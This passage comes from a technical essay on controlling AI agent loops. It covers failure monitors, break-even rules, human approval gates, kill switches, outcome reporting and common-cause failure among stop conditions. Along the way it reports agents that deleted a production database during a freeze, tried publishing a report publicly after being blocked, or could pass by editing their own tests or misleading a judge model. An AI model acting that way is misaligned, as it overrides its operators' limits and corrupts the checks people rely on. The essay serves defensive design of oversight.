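The detector saved tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but the scores varied too much to rule out a loss larger than 0.02, the margin Shrivastava had chosen. A fixed cap of three rounds saved more tokens at about the same quality, and the first draft alone scored highest of the four. On these questions, then, the detector improved on a cap of six rounds but not on a lower cap.

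The version that scored every draft stopped after 2.4 rounds on average and still used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because each score required calls to a model. When the critic's approval was the only way to stop early, every run went the full six rounds.

Shrivastava also picked out the highest-scoring draft for each question. These drafts scored 0.115 higher on average than the sixth drafts, but none of the practical rules could find them. When a draft stops changing, the writer has settled on an answer, which may be wrong.

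In the experiment, the same small model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote and graded the answers. The questions had short answers that a single draft could often provide, so the results may not hold for long reports or code.

### Who supplies the signal?

The working model can report that it is stuck. *BAGEN* (2026) tests a rule that ends a run as soon as the model predicts that it can't finish the task. Across the models tested, this rule saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On a set of short search tasks, it saved almost no tokens because the runs usually ended before the model predicted failure.

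It is safer to let a worker end a run as a failure than as a success, because wrongly giving up wastes one run, while wrongly declaring success delivers bad work. But some workers won't give up when they should. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 often didn't give up on the impossible coding tasks.

A program can also monitor the worker without questioning it, by using the probability that a language model assigns to each token it writes. *AgentStop* (2026) uses these probabilities to predict failure in agents that run on a person's own device. In its coding tests, failed runs tended to contain lower-probability tokens. No run succeeded after step 60, so a simple cap of 60 steps would have lost no successes on those tasks.

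#### A second model as monitor

A second model can read the worker's recent steps and estimate whether the run will fail, but every reading costs money. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a break-even rule. Let g be the share of the working cost that early stops save, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original working cost, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Then:

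```
new cost per success / old cost per success = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)
```

The monitor lowers the cost per success only if g is greater than m + r. In one test, Claude Opus 5 saved 16 percent of the working cost, but its monitoring cost 45 percent, so each success cost about a third more.

Liang and colleagues trained a much cheaper monitor from small models with 7 billion parameters, using completed runs and their test results. It reads the worker's last three actions and their results at step 5 and every third step after that. They set its threshold so that it would stop no more than 5 percent of the successful runs in a calibration set. They then tested it on two benchmarks of repair tasks from real software projects, SWE-bench Verified and the costlier SWE-bench Pro:

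| Benchmark and working model | Change in cost per success | Successes kept | Failures stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% |

In each row, the small monitor gave a lower cost per success than any of the three large models that Liang and colleagues tried as monitors. The large models saved money only on Claude Sonnet 4.6's Pro runs, where the work itself was expensive.

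The third row looks good only if cost is all that matters. Of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, the monitor stopped 40, more than five times the intended rate. Under the break-even rule, each lost success is worth what an average success costs to produce, but a team that needs the checkout module finished would value it more. The share of successes lost rose from 1 percent on Verified to 28 percent on Pro, so a threshold chosen on one set of tasks may not suit another.

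#### Hard task or bad attempt?

A monitor that predicts failure may only be detecting hard tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 147,002 recorded runs, including many repeated attempts at the same tasks. It measured how often a predictor scored a successful run better than a failed one, which guessing would do half the time. After 20,000 tokens, a predictor based on the task description and the worker's actions was right 61 percent of the time when comparing runs across all tasks in the main collection, but it did no better than guessing when comparing attempts at the same task. A small neural monitor trained on pairs of attempts also did no better than guessing, even though most of the workers had already run tests by that point.

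Liang and colleagues had only one run of each task by each working model, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. For a loop stuck on an impossible task, recognizing the task would be enough. But as Srinivasan and colleagues point out, a team that can judge a task's difficulty from its description should do so before using 20,000 tokens on it.

The distinction matters most when a program stops one attempt to start another. Srinivasan and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a program had abandoned low-scoring runs at 20,000 tokens and restarted them with the rest of the budget. In 216 of 224 combinations of worker, budget and threshold, letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens. With a total budget of 75,000 tokens, for example, one worker solved 46.2 percent of tasks when it continued and 41.5 percent when the program restarted the lower-scoring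 half of its runs.

Restarts work better if they keep the unfinished work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) combines a failure monitor with retries that can reuse the stopped run's edits. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, this method saved 14.6 to 20.4 percent of tokens with a threshold meant to stop at most 5 percent of runs that would have succeeded. With a looser threshold and one model, retries that kept the edits raised the success rate from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, while retries from scratch raised it to 66.8 percent.

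#### The checker's evidence

In a loop that already runs a checker after each attempt, the checker's score is the progress signal that takes the least extra computation, because it needs no more model calls. The worker can't raise the score just by sounding confident, but the score is reliable only if the worker can't edit the tests. The score also arrives only at the end of an attempt, so a detector that reads individual steps can catch a worker repeating the same command much earlier.

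A stalled score can be a useful signal even when the checker is faulty. In the checkout loop, the score stays at 39 because one test is wrong, and the window ends the run after three attempts without progress. If the test script couldn't open its database, the score would stay at zero and the window would end the run just as quickly. The controller can't distinguish either case from a worker that isn't good enough, but in all three cases another attempt is unlikely to help.

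## When should a person decide, and what should a stopped loop report?

The no-progress window ends the checkout run after attempt 6, but the controller can't determine why the score stalled. A person who compares the failing test with the specification can see within minutes that the two conflict on an order of exactly $50.

That person can also settle the disagreement between the test and the specification. Here the test is wrong, but the same failure would appear if the shop had changed its delivery terms and nobody had updated the specification. Only someone who knows the business, or asks, can decide which to correct. The worker shouldn't decide, because it could then pass by weakening the tests.

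Macedo ranks human approval lowest of five levels of checks and calls it supervision rather than verification. That ranking makes sense for finding bugs, but an automatic test can't show whether the task itself is the right one, because the test is part of the task.

### Three jobs for a person

A person can approve a step before it happens, decide what to do with a stalled run, or stop a run from outside.

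A person's approval is most useful before a step that nobody can undo. The checkout team could reverse a merge, but if the new code had already gone live, some customers might have paid the wrong amount. The program must block the step until a person approves it. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an agent that deleted a production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave production alone, but nothing in the program enforced it.

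When a run stalls, a person has to find out why. They might then correct the test, supply a missing password, allow more attempts at a task that is hard but possible, or give up. Once somebody corrects the delivery test, the code from attempt 3 may pass unchanged. If the team doubled the $20 budget without correcting the test, it would pay for ten more failures.

An operator needs a kill switch to stop a run at once when they notice a problem that no limit measures. For example, the worker might test the shop's order emails by sending them to real customers. The cost and running time would look normal, and the test score might even be rising.

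In Strands Agents, a stop button can cancel an agent. The agent skips any tool calls it hasn't started and returns "cancelled" as its reason for stopping. The cancel signal then clears, so the program can use the same agent again immediately. This is convenient in a chat application, but an outer loop that treats the cancellation as a failed attempt will try again. The kill switch therefore has to stop the outermost controller and any scheduler that would relaunch it.

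Few people would want to answer a question before every command. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers when they wanted coding agents to check in with them. Sixty-five percent wanted check-ins for changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted them when instructions were ambiguous.

### A run that waits for an answer may wait forever

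A human gate holds back an action but doesn't end the run. In the controller listed in the first section, the program asks for approval inside the loop and can't check the clock again until somebody answers. If the tests pass at 6:15 on Friday evening and the approver has gone home, the run waits almost 63 hours, until Monday morning. If the approver has left the company, it may wait forever. Waiting uses no model calls, but the team may be paying for a test server, and the new code goes out of date as colleagues change the rest of the shop.

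Bhardwaj and colleagues' proof for multi-step jobs excludes any run in which a step is waiting for a person, because a budget on the machine's work can't make a person reply. In their procedure, the program returns when it reaches this pause, but the run stays open.

The remedy is a deadline, together with a default action that the program takes if nobody answers. Let W be the time limit for the work and G the time limit for a check, as before. If the run can ask for approval at most h times and each request expires after a time D, then:

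```
longest run ≤ W + G + h × D
```

With 90 minutes of work, 2 minutes for the last check and one request that expires after 24 hours, the checkout run ends within 25 hours and 32 minutes, provided the controller stops the work clock while it waits and doesn't reset it afterwards. The cap on requests is necessary because a worker could otherwise keep the run open by asking repeatedly. The deadline also needs a timer outside the waiting program.

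The program has several possible defaults:

| If nobody answers | Effect on the checkout loop | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The code goes into the shop without a review | The gate gives no protection when the approver is away |
| Refuse and end the run | The finished code stays saved but unmerged | Delay |
| Refuse and let the worker continue | The worker looks for something else to do | It may find a worse way to reach the same goal |
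| Ask someone else | A colleague receives the request | That person may not answer either |

For the merge, the default should be to refuse and end the run. This delays the merge by a weekend at most, since somebody can rerun the tests against the current code on Monday and approve it then. Asking a colleague can shorten the delay, but the request to the last person on the list still needs a deadline and a default.

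Anthropic's coding agent has an "auto mode" in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries something else. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and a person is asked to decide. If the agent is running without a screen where someone could answer, the program ends the process.

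A limit on refusals is sensible because agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive. The agent then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

Refusing isn't always safe. If a job is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, stopping could leave both unusable. The default should then be a tested procedure for undoing the move. Better still, the team can put the gate before the move begins.

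The deadline also has to allow for how slowly people reply. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The median wait for a review was 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each reviewer's record and 13.5 hours in the later half. A program with a one-hour deadline would refuse a lot of finished work before anyone had looked at it.

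### Do frequent gates become a formality?

People who answer the same question all day may stop reading it. Anthropic first reported that its users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97 percent. A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless.

A better test is to plant a command that people ought to refuse. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

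These figures come from a company that was promoting auto mode as the alternative to manual approval. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop.

Even so, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier let through and behaved the same way, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89 to 89.6 percent.

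The evidence on code review is more mixed. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten submissions from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the second, and they made 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth than in the first. The typical submission didn't get smaller, and the approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects.

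Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers commented less as they approved more. But reviewers would also comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the study did not directly measure whether it had. Nearly two thirds of the later reviews ended without approval, so these reviewers were still judging the code.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its commands without a close look. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, as did 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70 percent among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43 percent among the others. These figures are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to represent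 all developers. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time.

Some approval prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

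The objection is therefore strong against asking about every command, but weaker against asking a few questions about larger decisions. If the checkout worker ran 20 commands per attempt and needed permission for each, 12 attempts would produce 240 prompts. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of permission requests. These rates show that people sometimes refuse, but they don't prove that people read plans more carefully, because plans may be wrong more often than single commands.

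*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a whole plan as one way to reduce fatigue. The drawback is that the person approves the plan before its details exist. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several approval policies and found that their ranking depended on how quickly it assumed people tire. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are about the actions that matter.

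The checkout team needs a person to decide before the merge and after a stall. The merge request should show the changed lines and the test results, and explain how to undo the merge. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve four risky types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Careful people may be more likely both to inspect changes and to scrutinize risky actions, so displaying the changed lines might not by itself make anyone more careful.

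### Five ways for a run to end

A person who arrives after a run has stopped needs to know what kind of stop it was. Bhardwaj and colleagues define five outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | What the checkout team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Done | The checker passed the work | Use the code |
| Halted | A limit ended the run before the work passed | Find out whether the task, the worker or the limit was at fault |
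| Paused | The run is waiting for an approval | Answer, or let the deadline expire |
| Killed | An operator used the kill switch | Look for half-finished actions before restarting |
| Error | The checker couldn't judge the work | Repair the checker before running the worker again |

Their procedure also reports "killed" if the worker changes files that it isn't allowed to touch, such as the checker's own code.

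Only "done" means that the worker succeeded. "Halted" means that the worker used its chances and didn't succeed, while "error" means that nobody knows whether it succeeded. "Halted" and "error" can look identical when they happen. Suppose the worker has to produce a file of delivery rates, and the checker compares it with a reference file. If either file is garbled, the checker can't read it and gives the same error message.

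If the worker's file is garbled, the checker should reject the work and explain why, because the worker can fix the file on the next attempt. If the reference file is garbled, the run should stop with an error, because the worker has no permission to change that file and further attempts would be wasted. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish the two cases by who owns the file. The loop's author lists the protected files before the run, and only a missing or unreadable file on that list, or a faulty command to start the checker, counts as an error. An empty or garbled file from the worker counts as failed work.

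They adopted this rule after 24 of their checkers reported an error when the worker's file was empty or malformed, which ended those runs even though the worker could have tried again. The mistake also distorted their measurements of the checkers. Of 233 altered test files, 84 were left out of the calculation as "not judged", and the error rate for the rest looked perfect.

The opposite mistake, reporting a broken check as failed work, wastes money. If the checkout tests can't open their database and the checker reports failed work, the no-progress window allows three attempts, costing $6, and the team then looks for a bug in code that may be fine. If the checker reports an error instead, the run stops after one attempt and the team knows to look at the database. The controller can retry the check a few times in case the outage is brief, without paying for more work.

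A stopped loop should also report which limit ended it. If it went too long without progress, the team should suspect a problem with the task. If it ran out of budget while its score was still rising, more money might help. Of the fifty loops in Macedo's catalogue, 74 percent specify the states in which they can end.

### Why a limit reached is never a success

The controller should not record the checkout run as a success when only 39 of 40 tests pass. If it does, the next program may start building on the code, the scheduler won't try again, and nobody will have a reason to read the handoff.

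A loop that stops without succeeding can report success by accident. By convention, exit code 0 means success. A controller that reaches its attempt cap, leaves the loop and ends normally will usually return 0, and the next program will go ahead as if the task had succeeded. To prevent this, the controller has to explicitly return a different code. The worker's final summary must not change the reported outcome, however confident it sounds.

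The team may still decide that 39 passing tests are enough and have a person accept the code with a known failure. The record should then name the failing test and the person who accepted the code, and the run should stay "halted".

### What the handoff should contain

For the stalled checkout run, a useful handoff might look like this:

```
outcome:          halted, no progress in 3 attempts
used:             6 attempts, $12, 30 minutes
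last check:       39 of 40 tests pass, unchanged since attempt 3
still failing:    delivery charge on an order of exactly $50
already tried:    three versions of the delivery rule (attempts 4-6)
saved work:       version from attempt 3, not merged
outside effects:  3 test orders created at the payment provider
                  1 more order requested, no reply, outcome unknown
worker's comment: the test seems to contradict the specification
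decision needed:  is delivery free on a $50 order?
```

The controller should fill in the outcome, the costs and the test results from its own records, because the worker may have crashed, and a worker stopped by a kill switch leaves no final summary. The worker's comment may be the most useful line for the person who takes over, but the report should label it as unchecked. Bhardwaj and colleagues ask the worker for a summary after a no-progress stop too, because a stuck worker's account of what it tried is especially helpful.

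Their software also saves the checker's command, its exit code and the end of its output for each attempt, so another person can see what a verdict was based on. File paths often include a user's account name, and test output can include customer data. The program should remove such private details before it saves the record. In their system, deleting them later would look like tampering, because each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the one before.

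When a loop stops before finishing, its latest version isn't always its best. A worker that has tried three more delivery rules may have broken something that worked after attempt 3, and a timer can end an attempt when the worker has changed only two of five related files. If the controller saves a version and its test score after every attempt, the next run can start from a version whose condition is known.

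Restoring the files doesn't undo what the worker did elsewhere. The three test orders still exist at the payment provider, and somebody may need to cancel them. The handoff should list which outside actions finished, which never started, and which have an unknown result. A kill switch can leave more results unknown, because a tool that is already running may finish after the operator presses stop.

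The fourth order is the dangerous one because it may have gone through, like the payment with the lost reply in Zhu and Wang's example, and resending it could leave the shop with two orders. The next worker should ask the provider whether the order exists before sending it again. If the provider accepts a unique identifier with each request, the worker can instead resend the order under the same identifier, and the provider will recognise the duplicate.

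## What makes exits independent, and what does independence buy?

The checkout team gets its handoff only because the no-progress window worked. If the window had failed, the budget would have ended the run after four more attempts and another $8. But if one typo in a shared settings file had disabled both, the run could have gone on much longer.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines it as the failure of two or more items within a specified time because of a single shared cause. Engineers distinguish the cause from the coupling factor, which lets the cause affect several parts at once. Here the cause is the typing error and the coupling factor is the shared file. The team can therefore check the file more carefully or keep the two settings in different places.

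### Two meanings of independence

Exits are structurally independent when they are separate components, read different signals, and can't be altered by the worker or by each other. Anyone who has the design can check this before the loop runs. Exits are statistically independent when one failing doesn't make another more likely to fail. A diagram can't prove this, because it depends on how often the exits fail together.

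Bhardwaj and colleagues define independence between the worker and the checker structurally. The two must be distinct objects, the checker must not read the worker's account of its own work, and the worker must be unable to change the checker's code. A validation step often meets only the first condition. If it is in the same codebase as the work, one edit can change both the work and the test that judges it. If it also reads the worker's summary, a persuasive summary may influence the verdict.

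Structural independence doesn't ensure statistical independence. Suppose the checkout team puts the attempt cap, the budget and the timer on three separate machines, each with its own settings. If a scheduler relaunches the loop as a new run, all three start again from zero. Each works as designed and none interferes with the others, but they fail together because their designers all attached the limit to the run instead of the task.

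The same thing happened in Bhardwaj and colleagues' software, where six programs for starting workers each had their own copy of the code that detects whether an attempt changed anything. Every copy compared the files with a snapshot from the start of the run. Once any attempt had written something, every later attempt appeared to have made changes too, so the no-progress window couldn't fire. All six copies had the same fault, so none could make up for another, and there were six places to fix it. The researchers replaced them with one function.

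Separate settings files can also contain the same mistake. Each of the 69 loops in the researchers' catalogue had its own file, but 65 of them allowed ten attempts and only 60 seconds for the whole run. A typical agent turn takes about 48 seconds, so most of these loops would have had time for only one attempt.

### Which faults disable which exits?

The four automatic limits in the first section's controller are lines in one program. Suppose they also share a settings file. A hung call, repeated crashes, a wrong settings file, or a worker that can edit the limits would each disable all four. Hou and colleagues warn that a framework's built-in cap doesn't help if developers misconfigure it or place it outside the path that repeats.

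The team now spreads the exits out:

- The controller keeps the attempt cap and the no-progress window. It saves their counts to disk and reads both limits from its own settings file.
- A gateway on another machine enforces the budget, using the token counts in the model provider's replies.
- The operating system on the worker's machine ends the program after 90 minutes. If the program crashes, the restarted copy gets a new 90 minutes.
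- A second model, the judge, reads the worker's notes and decides whether each attempt made progress. Its opinion replaces the test count in the no-progress window.
- An operator can switch off the worker's machine from outside.

The table shows whether each exit still works under each fault. The settings fault is in the controller's file, and the worker in the fifth column can edit anything on its own machine.

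| Exit | Hung call | Crash and restart | Wrong configuration file | Misreported token use | Worker can edit the limits | Misled judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt cap | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Budget | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Timer | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No-progress window | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kill switch, if someone is watching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

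The human gate has no row because it doesn't end a run that never passes. If the service that stores the shop's code enforces the approval, the gate keeps unapproved code out under all six faults.

No single fault now disables every automatic exit. But if a call hangs, only the timer can still stop the loop, and if the limits are editable, only the budget can. The kill switch would help in both cases, but nobody is there to use it on a Saturday night.

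The gaps in the table show where more protection is worth adding. If a scheduler on another machine enforced the deadline and stored the task's original start time, the timer would survive both a crash and a worker that edits its local files. A cap on model turns inside the controller would add much less, because its entry would match the attempt cap's in every column.

Two faults together can still defeat all four automatic exits. Editable limits disable the cap, the timer and the window, and misreported token use disables the budget.

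### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The table treats each exit as certain to work or certain to fail. Suppose instead that each of two exits fails in 5 percent of the cases where it should stop a runaway loop. This rate and the others in the calculation are invented. If the failures are independent, both exits fail in 0.25 percent of cases (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), or one in 400.

The beta-factor model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, allows for shared causes. Let q be the chance that one exit fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables every exit at once. The rest of its failures are independent. For n exits, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

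```
P(all n fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)^n
```

With q = 5 percent and β = 10 percent, the shared part is 0.5 percent. The two independent parts coincide in 0.045² = 0.20 percent of cases, so the total is 0.70 percent, almost three times the figure for fully independent exits.

| Number of exits | No shared failures | 5% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
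| 2 | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.013% | 0.26% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.25% | 0.50% |

If a tenth of failures are shared, a third exit lowers the risk only from 0.70 to 0.51 percent, and adding more exits cannot bring it below 0.5 percent. Keeping two exits and halving the shared failures would lower it slightly further, to 0.48 percent.

The model underestimates the benefit of adding some exits because it assumes that a shared cause disables every exit. In the checkout table, most faults leave at least two exits working. A third exit that the shared cause can't disable would therefore help more than the model suggests. The model underestimates the risk if the team counts exits that can't catch the failure. When a call hangs, the cap and the budget can't stop the loop, so the risk is the timer's 5 percent.

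The exits may also share the program that carries out the stop. If that program fails to act in 1 percent of cases, the total risk with two exits rises from 0.70 to about 1.7 percent, and adding a third exit lowers it only to 1.5 percent.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) models both effects in AI agents that vote on an answer. In its experiment, three models read official hazard statements from saved web pages about nine chemicals, ten times each, and the system kept every statement that a majority reported. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 cases in which one model failed. In the remaining case, a server error had removed one model's answer, so the other two had to agree, and one of them had left out a statement. This was the voting system's only failure, and it came through the rule for combining answers. With so few chemicals, the study couldn't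 show that voting was better than using the best model alone.

A team is unlikely to know its β. Industrial engineers often estimate it from a checklist about design, installation and maintenance, because measuring it directly is difficult. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. The checkout team needs far less reliability, but it would still need about 1,200 trials without a joint failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that two exits fail together in at most 0.25 percent of cases. The trials would also have to contain the same mix of faults as real use.

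### Programs that failed together

Programs written by different people can still fail on the same inputs. The classic evidence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority's answer. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

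Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the project. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted 28th program.

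The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. At those rates, independent failures would have produced about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed together, but there were 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One pair, with one program written at each university, failed together 325 times, when independent failures would have produced about two.

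About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification for either mistake.

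The experiment used one fairly small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other software. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of misdescribing it. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

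The comparison with exits is only partly fair because the 27 programs all calculated the same thing, while a timer and a budget measure different things and have fewer chances to share a mistake. Two separately written budget checks would be closer to the experiment. Both programmers might overlook parallel calls, for example, because they are a difficult part of the problem.

### Protection layers in process safety

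Chemical plants often combine different kinds of protection. A control system may keep the pressure in a tank within its normal range, while an alarm alerts an operator if the pressure rises too far and a separate shutdown system closes the inlet. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, distinguishes systems that keep a process within normal operating limits from those that detect a hazard and end it automatically.

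The international standard for such safety systems is IEC 61511, and its application guidelines include a separate clause on preventing common-cause and dependent failures (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003). Engineers count a protection layer against an accident only if the layer can stop the accident and the accident's cause doesn't also disable the layer. If a failed pressure sensor caused the accident, an alarm that reads the same sensor doesn't count. Similarly, the checkout team shouldn't count a timer that runs inside the controller as protection against a hung controller.

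Primatech, a safety consultancy, lists seven attributes that the Center for Chemical Process Safety has proposed for an independent protection layer: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. Several apply directly to the checkout loop:

- Functionality requires a layer to respond in time even when other layers have failed. A clock that the controller reads only between attempts doesn't meet this requirement.
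- Access security, applied to a loop, means that the worker can't edit its own limits.
- Management of change would require someone to review a new setting or a move to another machine. If the team moved the budget's settings into the controller's file for convenience, it would turn two separate faults into one.

The analogy has limits. Plant engineers have records of how often valves and sensors fail, but a team with a new loop usually doesn't. A software fault can recur every time the same conditions do, whereas a valve may wear out at random. Most importantly, a capable worker may change its behavior in response to a limit, which the pressure in a tank doesn't do, so exits that failed separately in ordinary tests may fail together in use.

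### One model as worker and judge

A loop can use the same model to do the work and to judge whether it is making progress. Suppose the checkout worker wrongly attributes the last failing test to a rounding error, and spends each attempt on a more elaborate way of rounding prices. A second copy of the model reads the notes, accepts this diagnosis and reports progress every time, so the no-progress window never stops the loop. Although the judge is a separate component with its own instructions, it makes the same mistake as the worker.

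If a loop must rely on a model's judgment, Macedo recommends using a different model to judge the work and warns against letting an agent approve its own. The evidence supports this, though changing models solves only part of the problem.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents failed on the same missions. When both used the same model, one failed on 39.4 percent of missions and the other on 37.2 percent. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent of missions, but both failed on 36.3 percent. Among missions where at least one agent failed, both failed 90 percent of the time. These results may exaggerate the effect of sharing a model, because one agent passed its work to the other, and poor work from the first could have caused the second to fail. Both agents were also workers, so the results don't directly measure how often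 a judge misses a worker's mistake.

According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, using different models weakened the association between the two agents' failures but did not eliminate it. Changing only the vendor did not weaken it.

Other comparisons show a similar pattern:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, which means that choosing a stronger judge may not make its errors more independent of the worker's.
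- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. Some of this is unavoidable. Two sensible forecasters who both give an event a 60 percent chance will make the same error if it doesn't happen.

The chemical study by Tunctürk and colleagues is weak evidence in the other direction. If the two less accurate models had failed independently, they should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. However, all of one model's failures came from a single chemical, and the other's came from three of the seven harder chemicals. By chance alone, those sets would have no chemical in common more than half the time.

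Bhardwaj and colleagues show that a model can serve as judge without making false accepts more likely if the work must also pass an ordinary test. The judge can then reject work that passes the test, but it can't overrule a rejection. This holds however poor the judge is, and even if the worker persuades it to accept bad work.

The checkout team can apply the same rule to progress. An attempt resets the no-progress window only if the number of passing tests reaches a new best and the judge also reports progress. The window then ends the run no later than it would with the test count alone. In the rounding example, the run ends after attempt 6 at the latest, because the count stays at 39. If either signal were enough to reset the window, the misled judge could keep the run going until another limit ended it.

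Requiring a test as well gives less protection if the same model wrote both the code and the test, because the model might omit the same case from both. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this the most important open problem in their work. They propose an experiment, not yet run, to compare how much of a model's faulty work gets past checkers written by that model and by a different one.

### Any exit may stop the run

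Separate exits also add code, settings and ways for something to break. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components. The failed vote on hazard statements shows how the rule for combining components can become a weak point.

Exits can also conflict. Suppose the model provider is slow and each checkout attempt takes 11 minutes. The 90-minute timer expires during attempt 9, with $4 left in the budget and the judge reporting steady progress. If a favourable report could override the timer, a misled judge would disable both the timer and the no-progress window, and the two exits would no longer be independent.

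Under the simplest rule, any exit can stop the run and no other exit can override that stop. A loop with money left in its budget must still stop when its timer runs out, and a person's approval of one action doesn't extend the deadline.

Under this rule, adding an exit can't make a run longer. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for the no-progress window, which can end a run but can't continue one that another rule would end. In their example, a progress measure reads a timestamp and so reports progress on every attempt. The window then never stops the loop, but the attempt cap still stops it exactly when it would have without the window. The same argument works for any exit that can only stop the run.

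Some older safety systems treat disagreement similarly. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system around Gothenburg, Sweden, that ran two programs side by side and turned the signals red if their results differed. The rule works because stopping trains is usually safe, unlike stopping a loop halfway through moving customer records.

The order of precedence decides which outcome the controller records when several things happen at once. It doesn't decide whether the run stops, because every row in this table ends it:

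| Order | What the controller finds | Outcome it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator has used the kill switch, or the worker has altered a protected file | Killed |
| 2 | The checker couldn't judge the work | Error |
| 3 | The checker passed the work and a person approved it | Done |
| 4 | A limit ended the run before the work passed | Halted, with the name of every limit reached |

If attempt 10 passes every test and uses the last of the $20, the outcome is "done" once a person approves the merge, because the loop needs no further attempt. If the operator used the kill switch during attempt 10, the outcome is "killed" even if the tests pass, because the operator may have seen something the tests don't measure. Bhardwaj and colleagues' procedure looks for changes to protected files before it runs the checker, so a worker that has altered the checker never gets a result from it.

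This rule will stop more good runs by mistake. Suppose each of three exits wrongly stops 2 percent of good runs and fails to stop 5 percent of runaway ones, all independently. The rates are again invented:

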